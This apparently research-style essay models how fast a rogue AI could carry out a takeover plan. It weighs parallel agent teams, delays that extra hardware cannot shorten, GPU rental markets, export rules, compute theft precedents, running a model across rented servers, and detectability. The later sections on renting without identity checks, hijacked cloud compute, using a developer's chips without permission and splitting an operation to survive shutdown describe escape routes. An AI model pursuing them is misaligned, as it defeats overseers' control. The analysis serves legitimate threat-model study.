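Early in 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked 16 agents to write a compiler for the C language from scratch. A compiler is a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, and this one had to be able to compile the kernel of the Linux operating system. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents succeeded within two weeks, writing 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions at a cost of just under $20,000.

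No agent coordinated the others. Each agent claimed a task by putting a small file in a shared folder, and if two claimed the same task, the system made the second choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's, and these changes often conflicted. Each session began with no memory of earlier ones and spent a good deal of time working out the state of the project, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed progress notes. They often rewrote functions that already existed, so he gave one agent the job of merging the duplicates. The agents started with the same knowledge of programming, but each had to find out separately what the others had done, which limits what identical copies gain from their shared start.

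At first the work was easy to divide because hundreds of separate tests were failing, and each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different small program and tried to get it to compile.

The agents then stalled when they reached the Linux kernel. The kernel has many files, but compiling and running it is a single test that either passes or fails. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini writes that having 16 agents "didn't help".

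He helped them make progress again with a new test. It compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established C compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files the agents' compiler had compiled. If it failed, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. Because the agents were checking different files, they found different bugs and could fix them at the same time. Afterwards they still had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

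The bugs were in different files, but the agents had to fix them in sequence because the test could reveal only one at a time. After Carlini changed the test, the same repairs had a much shorter span. A project can therefore look serial because of how somebody set it up, even when the underlying problem can be divided. This lends some support to the takeover claim, since a clever AI might see how to divide jobs that look indivisible to others.

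But this solution needed GCC, a finished product of the kind the agents were trying to build. An AI making something new would have no such reference to check against. Carlini, rather than the agents, thought of the solution, and he says that most of his effort went into tests and other parts of the agents' environment. Even with good tests, new features and repairs kept breaking existing features late in the project, and Carlini tried hard to fix several remaining faults without full success. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities, and more copies of the same model would not have raised those limits.

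### Teams against single agents

Neither Sumner nor Carlini ran the same project with a smaller team for comparison, so controlled comparisons have to come from smaller tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google Research, Google DeepMind and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked alone and a program joined their answers. In the second, a lead agent handed out the work and checked it. In the third, agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a lead agent with direct contact between members. The study tested 260 combinations of model, team type and benchmark, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It gave teams and single agents the same tools and total token budget.

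| Type of task | Success rate of a single agent | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in sequence | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Over all the tasks and team types, the average change was −0.3%. Financial analysis gained because it divides naturally. One agent could read the news about a company while another read its filings and a third looked at its operations. The planning task was to make objects in the game Minecraft. A single agent would look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object. Teams gave the lookup to one agent and had another check what materials were available, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the materials.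 Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the team spent much of its budget on messages.

These results measure success with a fixed amount of computing, not how long a task takes when computing is plentiful. Each team member had fewer tokens to think with than the single agent. An AI with stolen hardware could give every member a full budget, so the planning result probably understates how well its teams would do. They would still not finish sooner, because crafting an object has to wait until the materials are in place.

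The teams also talked much more and repeated a lot of work. A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns, a team with a lead agent 27.7, and the mixed type 44.3. Between 41% and 50% of the teams' work overlapped, though Kim and colleagues define this measure in one place as the similarity of the agents' outputs and in another as the share of subtasks that several agents did. They found that total turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7. If that held for large teams, a thousand agents would take about 400,000 turns, or about 400 each, compared with 16 each in a team of ten, so the larger team would probably be slower.

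That extrapolation deserves little weight. The formula comes from teams of at most four agents, and it mixes different types of team, so the type may explain part of the growth. In a side test with up to nine agents, one of the weaker models did best in teams of seven, and a stronger model did best in smaller teams. All the models date from 2025. The software and command-line tasks had only 20 problems per combination, too few for a difference of a few per cent to mean much.

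Wu and colleagues had teams of 1 to 32 agents, all using Kimi K2, write eight small web applications, including an online shop and a library system. The total number of tokens kept rising as they added agents, but the number per agent fell until there were around eight agents, then rose. If agents work simultaneously and write at the same speed, tokens per agent is a rough guide to how long they take, and teams of more than about eight would then be slower. But agents also wait for one another, and Wu and colleagues warn that tokens per agent doesn't directly measure the time a task takes. A small web application may also not contain enough separate work for 32 agents, whereas Bun clearly had enough for 64.

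They also designed a more orderly team, in which a coordinator gave agents specialised roles and limited the contact between them. Its work was about as good as that of existing systems and used a similar number of tokens, but it took longer, presumably because some agents had to wait for the coordinator.

### The time it takes to set up

If a project's span depends partly on how it is set up, an AI in a hurry would want to set its projects up well, but that also takes time. Sumner says he spent about three hours working out the porting guide with the model before any translation began. Agents then went through every data structure in the program to determine how long each piece of memory stays in use, and other agents checked the answers. A trial with three files came next.

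Two minutes into the first full run, agents were undoing one another's changes because they shared one working copy of the code. Separate copies for all of them would have filled the disk, so Sumner used four copies with 16 agents each. He had also left the disk on a slow setting, and one search could freeze all the agents' work for minutes. Later he wanted to split the program into about 100 packages that could compile separately, but some packages depended on each other in circles. One workflow had to decide where the interdependent code belonged, and another had to move it. The 16,000 errors that 64 agents could divide among themselves appeared only after that.

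Agents did much of this preparation in parallel. But several of the problems appeared only when the agents ran, so each correction had to wait for a failure. A more capable AI would foresee more of these problems. It could also reuse a good set-up, as Anthropic's developers seem to have done in their other migrations, and prepare one project while waiting for another. The work of Cursor's planner agents suggests that it could divide up a project without human help. These advantages are smaller for new kinds of project than for familiar ones, because nobody has yet written the tests.

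Suppose a team has 100 hours of repairs to make but can find them only one at a time, and that spending eight hours redesigning the test would let it split the repairs evenly among any number of agents. The job would then take 8 + 100/*n* hours with *n* agents, so ten agents would finish in 18 hours and a thousand in 8.1. Halving the redesign time would save the thousand agents four hours, while doubling their number would save three minutes.

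## Which digital waits ignore how much hardware you have?

In the invented breakdown of the 20-hour training job, a payment check took two hours and a supplier's approval took one. The AI computes nothing during those three hours, so extra machines cannot shorten them. Cryptographers have deliberately tried to build delays that extra machines cannot shorten, and their results show how well such delays can resist someone with a lot of hardware.

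### Time-lock puzzles

In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a chosen amount of time had passed. Their examples include sealed auction bids and a diary that stays closed for fifty years. One method is to use a key short enough for one computer to find in a month by trying every possibility. They rejected it because a thousand computers could split the keys and finish in under an hour.

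In a puzzle based on repeated squaring, the solver squares a number, divides the result by a fixed number *n*, keeps only the remainder, and then squares the remainder. The Register (2019) gives an example that starts from 2 with *n* = 253. The first ten remainders are 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. The third is 3 because 16² is 256, which is three more than 253. Each squaring needs the remainder before it, so a second machine can't work ahead without guessing that remainder. With such a small *n*, a few hundred machines could each start from a different guess and cover every possibility. A real puzzle uses an *n* with hundreds of digits, so the number of machines needed would also have hundreds of digits.

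Whoever creates the puzzle has a shortcut. In the example, the creator chose the primes 11 and 23, whose product is *n*, and so can work out that (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power of 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by 220 leaves 144, and 2 to the power of 144 gives the same final remainder, 71. The shortcut saves little here, but it can replace trillions of squarings with a few thousand multiplications. Anyone else would first have to find the two primes, which takes far longer than the squaring if the primes are large enough.

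Rivest and colleagues knew of no way to divide the squarings among machines, apart from a little parallel work within each squaring. That no better way exists is an unproven assumption, like the belief that some problems are inherently serial. They concluded that a faster computer would finish sooner, but that using more computers would not help.

### The 35-year puzzle

In April 1999, Rivest published a puzzle called LCS35 for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. It required about 80 trillion squarings, and he meant it to take 35 years. Rivest wrote in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* that a computer could do about 3,000 squarings a second in 1999. At that speed the puzzle would have taken about 850 years, but he expected computers to get 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that.

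Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the LCS35 puzzle in April 2019, 15 years early. According to *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle*, he used one core of his home computer. A team called Cryptophage finished less than a month later with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a single task. Rivest's slides, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019), give both running times, which we can use to calculate the average speeds.

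| Hardware | Squarings per second | Time for 80 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Typical computer in 1999 | 3,000 | About 850 years |
| Fabrot's home computer | 780,000 | 3 years and 3 months |
| Cryptophage's FPGA | 15 million | 2 months |

Rivest's forecast implied 50,000 to 65,000 squarings a second while Fabrot's computer was running, so the computer was at least 12 times faster than expected. This was partly because Rivest had released his code in Java and Fabrot switched to a faster arithmetic library. The FPGA ran a new squaring algorithm by Erdinç Öztürk, and some of its advantage probably came from parallel work inside each squaring. Rivest said in MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* that the resources needed for one squaring had fallen much more than he predicted.

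A million copies of Fabrot's computer would still have needed three years and three months to solve the puzzle. He told only close friends about his attempt, because he feared that somebody with a more powerful processor would overtake him. Extra machines could not shorten the wait, as intended, but a faster processor could, so the puzzle did not guarantee a length of time. An AI facing such a delay would gain nothing from a stolen data centre of ordinary processors, though it might gain a lot from better code or one unusual chip. Rivest has since issued a new puzzle, which should take at least 15 years, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*.

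Sayadi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles*, call these "step-lock" puzzles because they fix the number of steps, not the time. The paper proposes a puzzle that only one particular chip can solve. The chip's answers depend on tiny accidental variations in its manufacture, and each answer takes a certain amount of time. More machines or faster ones would not help unless somebody could imitate the chip, but machine-learning models have learned to imitate many chips of this kind.

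### Verifiable delay functions

Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues developed the idea further in *Verifiable Delay Functions* (2019). Computing a verifiable delay function takes a chosen number of steps in sequence, each input has only one correct output, and anyone can check that output quickly. Unlike a time-lock puzzle, which needs a creator who knows its secret, a verifiable delay function works on any input, including one that nobody knew in advance. *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency* (2026) reports tests on an Apple computer in which computing the output took longer as the number of steps rose, while checking it still took about 12 milliseconds.

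Boneh and colleagues give the example of a public lottery that derives its winning number from closing share prices. A trader who can push ten of the prices up or down in the last seconds before the market closes could compute all 1,024 possible results, then make the trades that lead to the best one. The lottery can prevent this by passing the prices through a function that takes an hour to compute, however many machines are used. The trader could run 1,024 machines at once, one for each result, but none would finish until after the market had closed. Starting earlier wouldn't help, because the other prices would not yet be known.

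More hardware increases the number of delay functions someone can compute in a day. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes running many separate chains on one GPU to keep the whole chip busy. Each chain is still sequential, so running many at once raises throughput without making any single chain finish sooner.

Faster hardware is again the main weakness. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) calls it reasonable to assume that an attacker's hardware is ten times faster than everyone else's. Cryptophage's FPGA was about 20 times as fast as Fabrot's home computer, so ten may be too low when the other party uses ordinary equipment. A lottery can allow for faster hardware by making the delay longer, but Boneh and colleagues warn that a tenfold advantage would be a serious problem for anyone using a long computation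 to prove a record's age.

Parallel hardware may also be of some use. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, backed a delay function called MinRoot. Its designers wanted no attacker to be able to compute it more than twice as fast as the reference version, even with massive parallelism. Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues report in *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot* that cryptographers found an attack in three days. The attack divides one step, extracting a root, among about 33 million processors, which together finish sooner than one. It also refuted the assumption that the steps of two other delay functions could not be divided. Herold and colleagues advised against using such functions in Ethereum for the time being.

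This is some evidence for the takeover claim, because experts had thought these steps could not be split up. But the gain depends on how quickly the processors can communicate, and 33 million of them is a lot of hardware to speed up one short calculation. The attack did not target the repeated squaring in Rivest's puzzles.

### Bitcoin's ten minutes

Bitcoin maintains a delay even though the work behind it divides almost perfectly. Its users record payments in batches called blocks. Computers known as miners compete to add the next block by making huge numbers of random guesses, and twice as many machines make twice as many guesses a second. To stop blocks from arriving faster as people add hardware, the network changes the difficulty of a winning guess after every 2,016 blocks, as EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Keeps Average Block Time Near 10 Minutes* explains. At ten minutes each,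 2,016 blocks take two weeks, so

new difficulty = old difficulty × two weeks / time the last 2,016 blocks took.

If a newcomer doubles the network's hardware just after an adjustment, by adding as much as all the existing miners have, blocks arrive every five minutes and the next 2,016 take one week. The difficulty then doubles, and the average interval returns to ten minutes. Ordinary network growth has the same effect on a smaller scale. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) reports that the difficulty rose by 7.61% on 27 November 2026, from 134.82 trillion to 145.09 trillion. By the formula, blocks had been arriving about every 9.3 minutes, and the adjustment cancelled that gain of 42 seconds per block.

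Ten minutes is an average. Because the guesses are random, about 5% of blocks take more than half an hour. Waiting for six blocks before treating a payment as final takes an hour on average, but more than 90 minutes about 12% of the time.

### Distance, timetables and quotas

Extra hardware does not shorten the time a signal takes to travel. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message to a computer 10,000 kilometres away and its reply take at least a tenth of a second. A thousand such exchanges, each depending on the last, take 100 seconds, and a million take nearly 28 hours. Moving the program closer to the other computer or asking for more in each message reduces the wait, and neither requires more machines. Sayadi and colleagues mention a system called CaSCaDE that uses signal travel time to create a deliberate delay by sending messages between satellites.

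Some digital waits follow a timetable, so extra hardware doesn't shorten them. Rivest and colleagues suggested an alternative to their own time-lock puzzle, in which trusted agents publish a new secret key at the start of each hour. A message locked with the three o'clock key becomes readable at three o'clock, and the recipient has nothing to compute in the meantime. With a ten-year puzzle, someone who starts five years late gets the answer about 15 years after it was set. Many ordinary delays follow a timetable too. Most share trades in the United States settle on the next working day, so a trade made on a Friday normally settles on Monday. A company may run its backups or process its orders once a night, and anything that arrives a minute late waits until the following night.

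*Usage limits.* Suppose an online service accepts 60 requests a minute from each customer. A customer with 10,800 requests needs three hours, whether they own one computer or a thousand. If the service also has an overall limit of 6,000 requests a minute, and a thousand customers each send 60 a minute, it can answer only a tenth of the requests, and each customer's 10,800 take 30 hours. Additional customers can increase total use until the service reaches its overall limit, but after that they only reduce everyone's share. Bitcoin's block interval works like the overall limit, since miners who join the network compete for the same 144 blocks a day.

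### When the waits add up

Suppose an AI starts a job at 9 a.m. on Monday. It pays for some data in Bitcoin and waits an hour for six blocks. Downloading the data takes three hours under the service's per-customer limit, and processing it takes 13.5 hours on the AI's machines. Another organisation's job, which runs at 2 a.m. each night, then picks up the result.

| Version of the plan | Processing ends | Nightly job runs | Total (hours) |
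|---|---|---|---|
| Every step in order | Tuesday 02:30 | Wednesday 02:00 | 41 |
| Ten times the machines | Monday 14:21 | Tuesday 02:00 | 17 |
| Unlimited machines | Monday 13:00 | Tuesday 02:00 | 17 |
| Original machines, payment during the download | Tuesday 01:30 | Tuesday 02:00 | 17 |

In the first version, the processing finishes half an hour too late and the AI loses a whole day. Hardware only 4% faster would have caught the earlier run, and so saved 24 hours. Beyond that, even unlimited machines save nothing, because the result simply waits for the nightly job. (The second and third versions assume that the processing divides perfectly.)

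The last version saves as much time as unlimited machines do, with no extra hardware. It assumes that the service lets the download begin before the payment is final, so the one-hour wait overlaps with the three-hour one. When waits run at the same time, the total delay is the length of the longest one.

A plan may also avoid a wait entirely. If the AI didn't need the other organisation's nightly job, unlimited machines and a payment that overlapped with the download would cut the total to three hours, all spent downloading. An AI that already had the data would not need those three hours either. These cases count against treating fixed waits as a general barrier to fast digital plans. Many fixed waits last seconds or minutes, and an AI can do other work in the meantime. Time-lock puzzles and verifiable delay functions are also rare outside cryptography, so most plans would never involve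 one.

The reply is weaker for plans that repeatedly need something from other people's systems. Thirty exchanges with a computer 10,000 kilometres away take three seconds. Thirty Bitcoin payments take about 30 hours if each depends on the one before and waits for six blocks. If trades settle on the next working day, thirty trades that each need the money from the last take six weeks, twice as long as the regulator in the earlier example needs to reach a decision.

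## How much compute could be bought or stolen, and how quickly?

All the speedups so far came from machines someone already had. An AI that has to acquire machines first may find most of the good ones taken.

Epoch AI measures the world's AI hardware in H100-equivalents, so a chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100 counts as 2.3. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the total had passed 15 million. The chips needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* says Google owns about five million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's supply, which implies a total nearer 20 million. The stock tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so it is probably much larger by now.

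The 20-hour training run of a 70-billion-parameter model needed about 12,000 H100s running at full theoretical speed, which is less than 0.1% of even the lower total. For an AI that needs compute quickly, the number of free chips matters more than the total. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025. They rent much of it out, but mostly to customers with existing multi-year commitments.

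SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes three parts of the rental market. AI developers sign four- or five-year deals for tens of thousands of chips, smaller companies take contracts of three months to three years, and short-term customers often get whatever is left. In the spring of 2026, on-demand machines, which customers rent by the hour without a contract, were sold out for every type of GPU. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

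The shortage eased a little at the end of 2026. *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that rentals of under three years had almost stopped for most of the year because nearly all new chips went into contracts of up to five years. Contract prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips then fell by 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most of those contracts. By early December, a customer could reserve up to 20,000 GB300s, starting in February 2027.

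### What an hour costs

In October 2026, the hourly price of an H100 depended heavily on how a customer bought the time. The first two prices below come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the other two come from price lists that IntuitionLabs checked.

| Measure | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| Index of actual transactions with newer cloud companies | 2.74 |
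| Median advertised price | 3.53 |
| Amazon, prepaid block of time | 5.97 |
| Amazon, on demand | 6.88 |

Newer chips cost more to rent. A B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 a few weeks later, up from $4.55 a year before, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported in the autumn that H200 rental prices had risen by 160% since January.

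A short job would be affordable at these prices. Running 12,000 H100s for 20 hours takes 240,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $660,000 at the transaction price and $1.65 million at Amazon's on-demand price. A real run would cost more. Even with the money, an AI would still have to find someone willing to rent out 12,000 connected chips for less than a day.

More money cannot quickly create new supply. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two common types of memory to reach four to five times their level of a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators postponed or abandoned new clusters. Power is also short. TecnoAndroid's *SpaceX cerca GPU NVIDIA GB300 per Grok* reports that Amazon bought about €4.3 billion of GB300 racks in October but could not run them because it lacked the equipment to power them.

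### A large order in a hurry

A provider of on-demand machines usually keeps its price fixed for long periods, but the number of free machines varies from day to day. Suppose a provider has 2,000 GPUs and customers are using 1,900 of them. Someone who wants eight can rent them immediately at the listed price, but someone who wants 1,000 has to wait for 900 more to come free. If customers rent for 30 days at a time and their end dates are evenly spread, about 63 GPUs come free each day, so the large order takes two weeks to fill even if it gets all of them.

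Offering a higher price might shorten the wait, but SemiAnalysis found that customers kept their on-demand machines even as prices rose. Prices can also rise quickly when many buyers arrive at once. The investor Tunguz reported that the short-term price of Nvidia's B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks in the spring of 2026.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out AI chips, said in December that prices were falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs where network speed mattered little, and rising considerably for large groups with good networks. Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* explains that the same chip can have two prices because some customers need many chips at once, exchanging data quickly, while others can spread independent jobs over small groups. An AI with a single training run to finish needs a large group with a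 good network.

Musk has an interest in people believing that large clusters are getting more expensive, but his own company's prices are partly evidence against that. *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (Sen) reports that SpaceX was looking for a new tenant for about 50,000 H200s at around $5 per GPU-hour, when others were paying $6.53. However, H200s are older chips, and SpaceX was offering them for early 2027. A large cluster can evidently become available at a reasonable price, but not at a few hours' notice.

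Large suppliers also want commitments. In *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, Hindustan Times reports that cloud companies have moved to multiyear contracts, often with as much as 30% due in advance, and sometimes require a guarantor. At the B300 price of $7.19 per chip-hour, even a one-year contract for 20,000 chips would cost $1.26 billion, and a 30% deposit would be $378 million. An AI would owe the full price even if it needed the chips for only two days.

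Most large cloud providers also set quotas, which limit how many machines of each type an account can run. New customers often start with a GPU quota that is low or zero and have to ask for more. This is a small nuisance for an established company, but it causes a real delay for a new customer who suddenly wants thousands of chips.

### Who the customer is and where the chips are

Identity checks vary. One forum commenter reported renting three servers with eight H100s each without an identity check. Twenty-four GPUs are plenty for some jobs, but the 20-hour run needs 500 times as many.

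New US rules are making providers check large customers more closely. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, had previously advised that renting out computing power did not count as exporting. The agency changed its position with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit also applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres. Companies already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

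The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Exporters have to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers. If a data centre won't supply enough information, the exporter has to resolve the matter before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

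The rule concerns a customer's ownership and headquarters, not whether a person or an AI placed the order. It may still slow a rogue AI's large orders, because answering questions about ownership takes time. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a bill that would go further by letting the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. The House had passed it by late November, but it was not yet law.

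The proposed Chip Security Act would require a way of finding out where advanced chips are. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) lists inspections, sworn statements from companies, or a signal that a chip sends when it connects as options. Congressman Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply. A trade association to which Nvidia belongs had called the requirements potentially unworkable. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass.

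These checks would do little to stop an AI from renting or hijacking chips remotely, because the chips stay where they are. The bill also provides no way to switch chips off. Foster plans to propose a stricter system in 2027, in which a chip would have to verify an operating licence before it could connect. That could be much more effective, since an operator without a licence could not easily use stolen chips.

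### What thieves have managed so far

The nearest precedent for an AI stealing compute is people stealing it to mine cryptocurrency. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Nebraska man with defrauding two cloud providers of more than $3.5 million worth of computing between January and August 2021, and he later pleaded guilty. At the October 2026 transaction price, that sum buys nearly 1.3 million H100-hours, or about 220 H100s running for the whole eight months. Those 220 H100s would need about 45 days to complete the 20-hour training run.

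Other cases involved more machines. In January 2024, Ukrainian police arrested a man who they said had mined cryptocurrency on hijacked cloud accounts since 2021 and created more than a million virtual computers. A virtual computer can be a small share of one server, and the police total does not show how many ran at once. In early 2018, the security company Proofpoint counted more than 526,000 infected Windows computers in a single mining network that had operated since at least May 2017. Probably few of them had chips suited to a large AI model.

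Thieves have held on to stolen computing for many months, far longer than a 20-hour job needs. These well-known cases probably lasted longer than most, but they don't set an upper limit for an AI better at breaking in than any of these thieves.

Cryptocurrency mining is an unusually convenient use for stolen machines because the program is small, each machine can guess without waiting for the others, and losing one machine loses only its own guesses. Copying a large AI model takes hours, but when Google examined 50 hijacked cloud machines in 2021, it found that in 58% of cases the mining software had arrived within 22 seconds of the break-in.

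### A model spread over twenty servers

One forum commenter calculated how well a model with 10 trillion parameters could run on ordinary rented servers. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 10 terabytes, but a server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of fast memory. The commenter therefore divided the model's layers among twenty servers, each of which passes its results to the next at one gigabyte per second.

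For every token, a server must send a list of 32,768 numbers, or about 32 kilobytes. The connection can therefore carry at most about 30,000 tokens a second. The commenter halved this to 15,000 to allow for imperfect use.

The example assumes that each token uses a quarter of the parameters, with two operations per parameter. That makes 5 trillion operations per token, or 250 billion on each server. At 15,000 tokens a second, each server does 3.75 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is 20% to 25% of what its chips could do, because the servers spend most of their time waiting for the network.

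The commenter thought a one-gigabyte connection was borderline but would probably work, and warned that the calculation was a hasty reconstruction that might contain mistakes. A less reliable connection would make things worse, as would a model that uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token, such as Kimi K2, which uses about a thirtieth. If the example model used 1/32 of its parameters per token instead of a quarter, the network would carry the same 15,000 tokens but the chips would be busy only about 3% of the time.

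Fifteen thousand tokens a second is a respectable throughput for 160 GPUs, which would cost about $440 an hour at the transaction price. The latency may be much worse, because each token has to pass through all twenty servers in turn. If the servers are at different sites and each message takes 50 milliseconds, one copy writes at most one token a second, compared with about 50 on an ordinary A100. To reach the full throughput, the AI then has to work on 15,000 separate texts at once. The twenty servers have only 2.8 terabytes of free memory, or less than 190 megabytes for each text.

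Messages take far less time between servers in a single data centre than between scattered machines, so communication delays mostly disappear there. Scattered machines work well for many separate jobs, such as scoring candidate designs, but poorly for a chain of thought that everything else is waiting for. Training over slow links involves similar compromises, as Covenant-72B showed.

### Acquisition has a span

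Before extra machines can speed up an AI's plan, the AI has to get money or access, obtain the machines, and copy the model and data to them. Each step depends on the one before, so their delays add up.

Suppose an AI starts with one eight-GPU server, which costs about $16,000 a month at the transaction price, and its work earns twice that. If it spends everything it earns on renting more servers, it doubles their number every month and reaches a thousand in ten months. If its work earns ten times the cost, it gets there in three months. SemiAnalysis considers returns of five to ten times plausible for people who use AI tools, but a rogue AI might not be able to keep as much of the value it produces. It could steal compute without earning money first, but breaking in also takes time.

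Getting capacity can be slow even for customers with plenty of money. Hindustan Times reports that a co-founder of Anthropic visited Musk in late March 2026 to arrange a rental, and that the companies announced a deal for more than 300 megawatts in May. A start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator needed 120 GPUs for two months in 2025 but could not find a suitable contract. Arcee, another AI company, had a commitment for capacity that fell through when the data centre was late.

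Copying is faster, but ten terabytes still take nearly three hours at one gigabyte per second. At one gigabit per second they take 22 hours, which is longer than the 20-hour job itself. Machines can pass on pieces as they receive them, so making a thousand copies need not take much longer than making one.

In a hypothetical example, an AI has 1,000 GB300s on 6 December 2026 and a job that will occupy them for 40 days. It reserves 20,000 more for 1 February, 57 days away. The job divides perfectly, and money, quotas and copying cause no delay.

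| Plan | Wait for chips (days) | Computing (days) | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the 1,000 chips it has | 0 | 40 | 15 January |
| Wait for the 20,000 | 57 | 2 | 3 February |

The 20,000 new chips would do the job in two days instead of 40, but they would arrive 17 days after the 1,000 old chips had finished it. Waiting for them would therefore delay the result by 19 days. Because the new chips take 57 days to arrive, they help only if the job would take longer than that on the old ones. A 90-day job could run on the old chips until the new ones arrive in February and then finish on all 21,000 in less than two days, saving about a month.

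This objection is weaker for small orders. An AI that could rent 72 GPUs within an hour to add to its own eight would finish a 20-hour job in three hours, if the job divided well among them. The delay in acquiring the machines also occurs only once, however many later steps use them. An AI that knows what it will need can order the chips while it works on something else, so that they are ready when the long job begins. But this requires predicting its needs weeks or months ahead, which companies find hard. Some have resold capacity because the demand they expected never came.

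### An AI that already has a cluster

An AI running inside a large developer's data centre could skip most of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the computing each of the five leading US developers used at the end of 2025, ranging from 615,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI to 1.74 million for OpenAI.

Two per cent of OpenAI's total is about 35,000 H100-equivalents. If enough of them were in one well-connected cluster, they could complete the 20-hour training run at about a third of their theoretical speed. The AI would need no rental contract, and its own model would already be there. It would need only permission to use the chips, or a way to use them without it. Sable, with its 200,000 GPUs, is in this position from the start, so the rental market hardly affects that story.

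But developers don't leave such clusters idle. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training and the rest to serving users, so an AI that took 35,000 chips would take them from somebody's work. Researchers at Google argue fiercely over which projects deserve computing power, according to Hindustan Times. Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back, told one of his teams that the company had cut the team's share in favour of another project. An AI in such a company might still have to wait, but for hours or days rather than until February.

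## Does a larger footprint raise the chance of being noticed?

Researchers would probably notice if an AI took 35,000 of their chips. An operation's *footprint* is the machines, accounts, payments and network traffic it uses at a given time. Its *exposure* is that footprint added up over time, for example in machine-hours. Ten machines running for 100 hours have the same exposure as 1,000 machines running for one hour, but a hundredth of the footprint.

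In 2024, commenters on an online forum argued about whether an AI that copies itself onto machines outside its developer's control would become easier to detect as it grew. One doubted that such an AI would be much of a threat, because it would have to improve as fast as the leading developers' systems with far less compute. Another replied that these AIs would have a vast supply of fairly skilled labour, which no human organisation has ever had. The sceptic answered that "the more labor they have, the more detectable they are", and the easier to shut down. The sceptic also thought it would be hard to stop an AI from making money through crime, but relatively easy to stop it from spending the money on compute.

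Another commenter argued that even a determined effort might not shut down everything, because an operation split into dozens or hundreds of separate parts could lose some and carry on. Insurgent groups and hacker networks have survived great efforts to eliminate them in much the same way. But the commenter accepted that the world could limit the operation's size. They did not claim that rogue AIs could hold 5% of the world's GPUs, or as many as a well-funded company, and they expected the AIs' position to worsen as people handled new chips more carefully.

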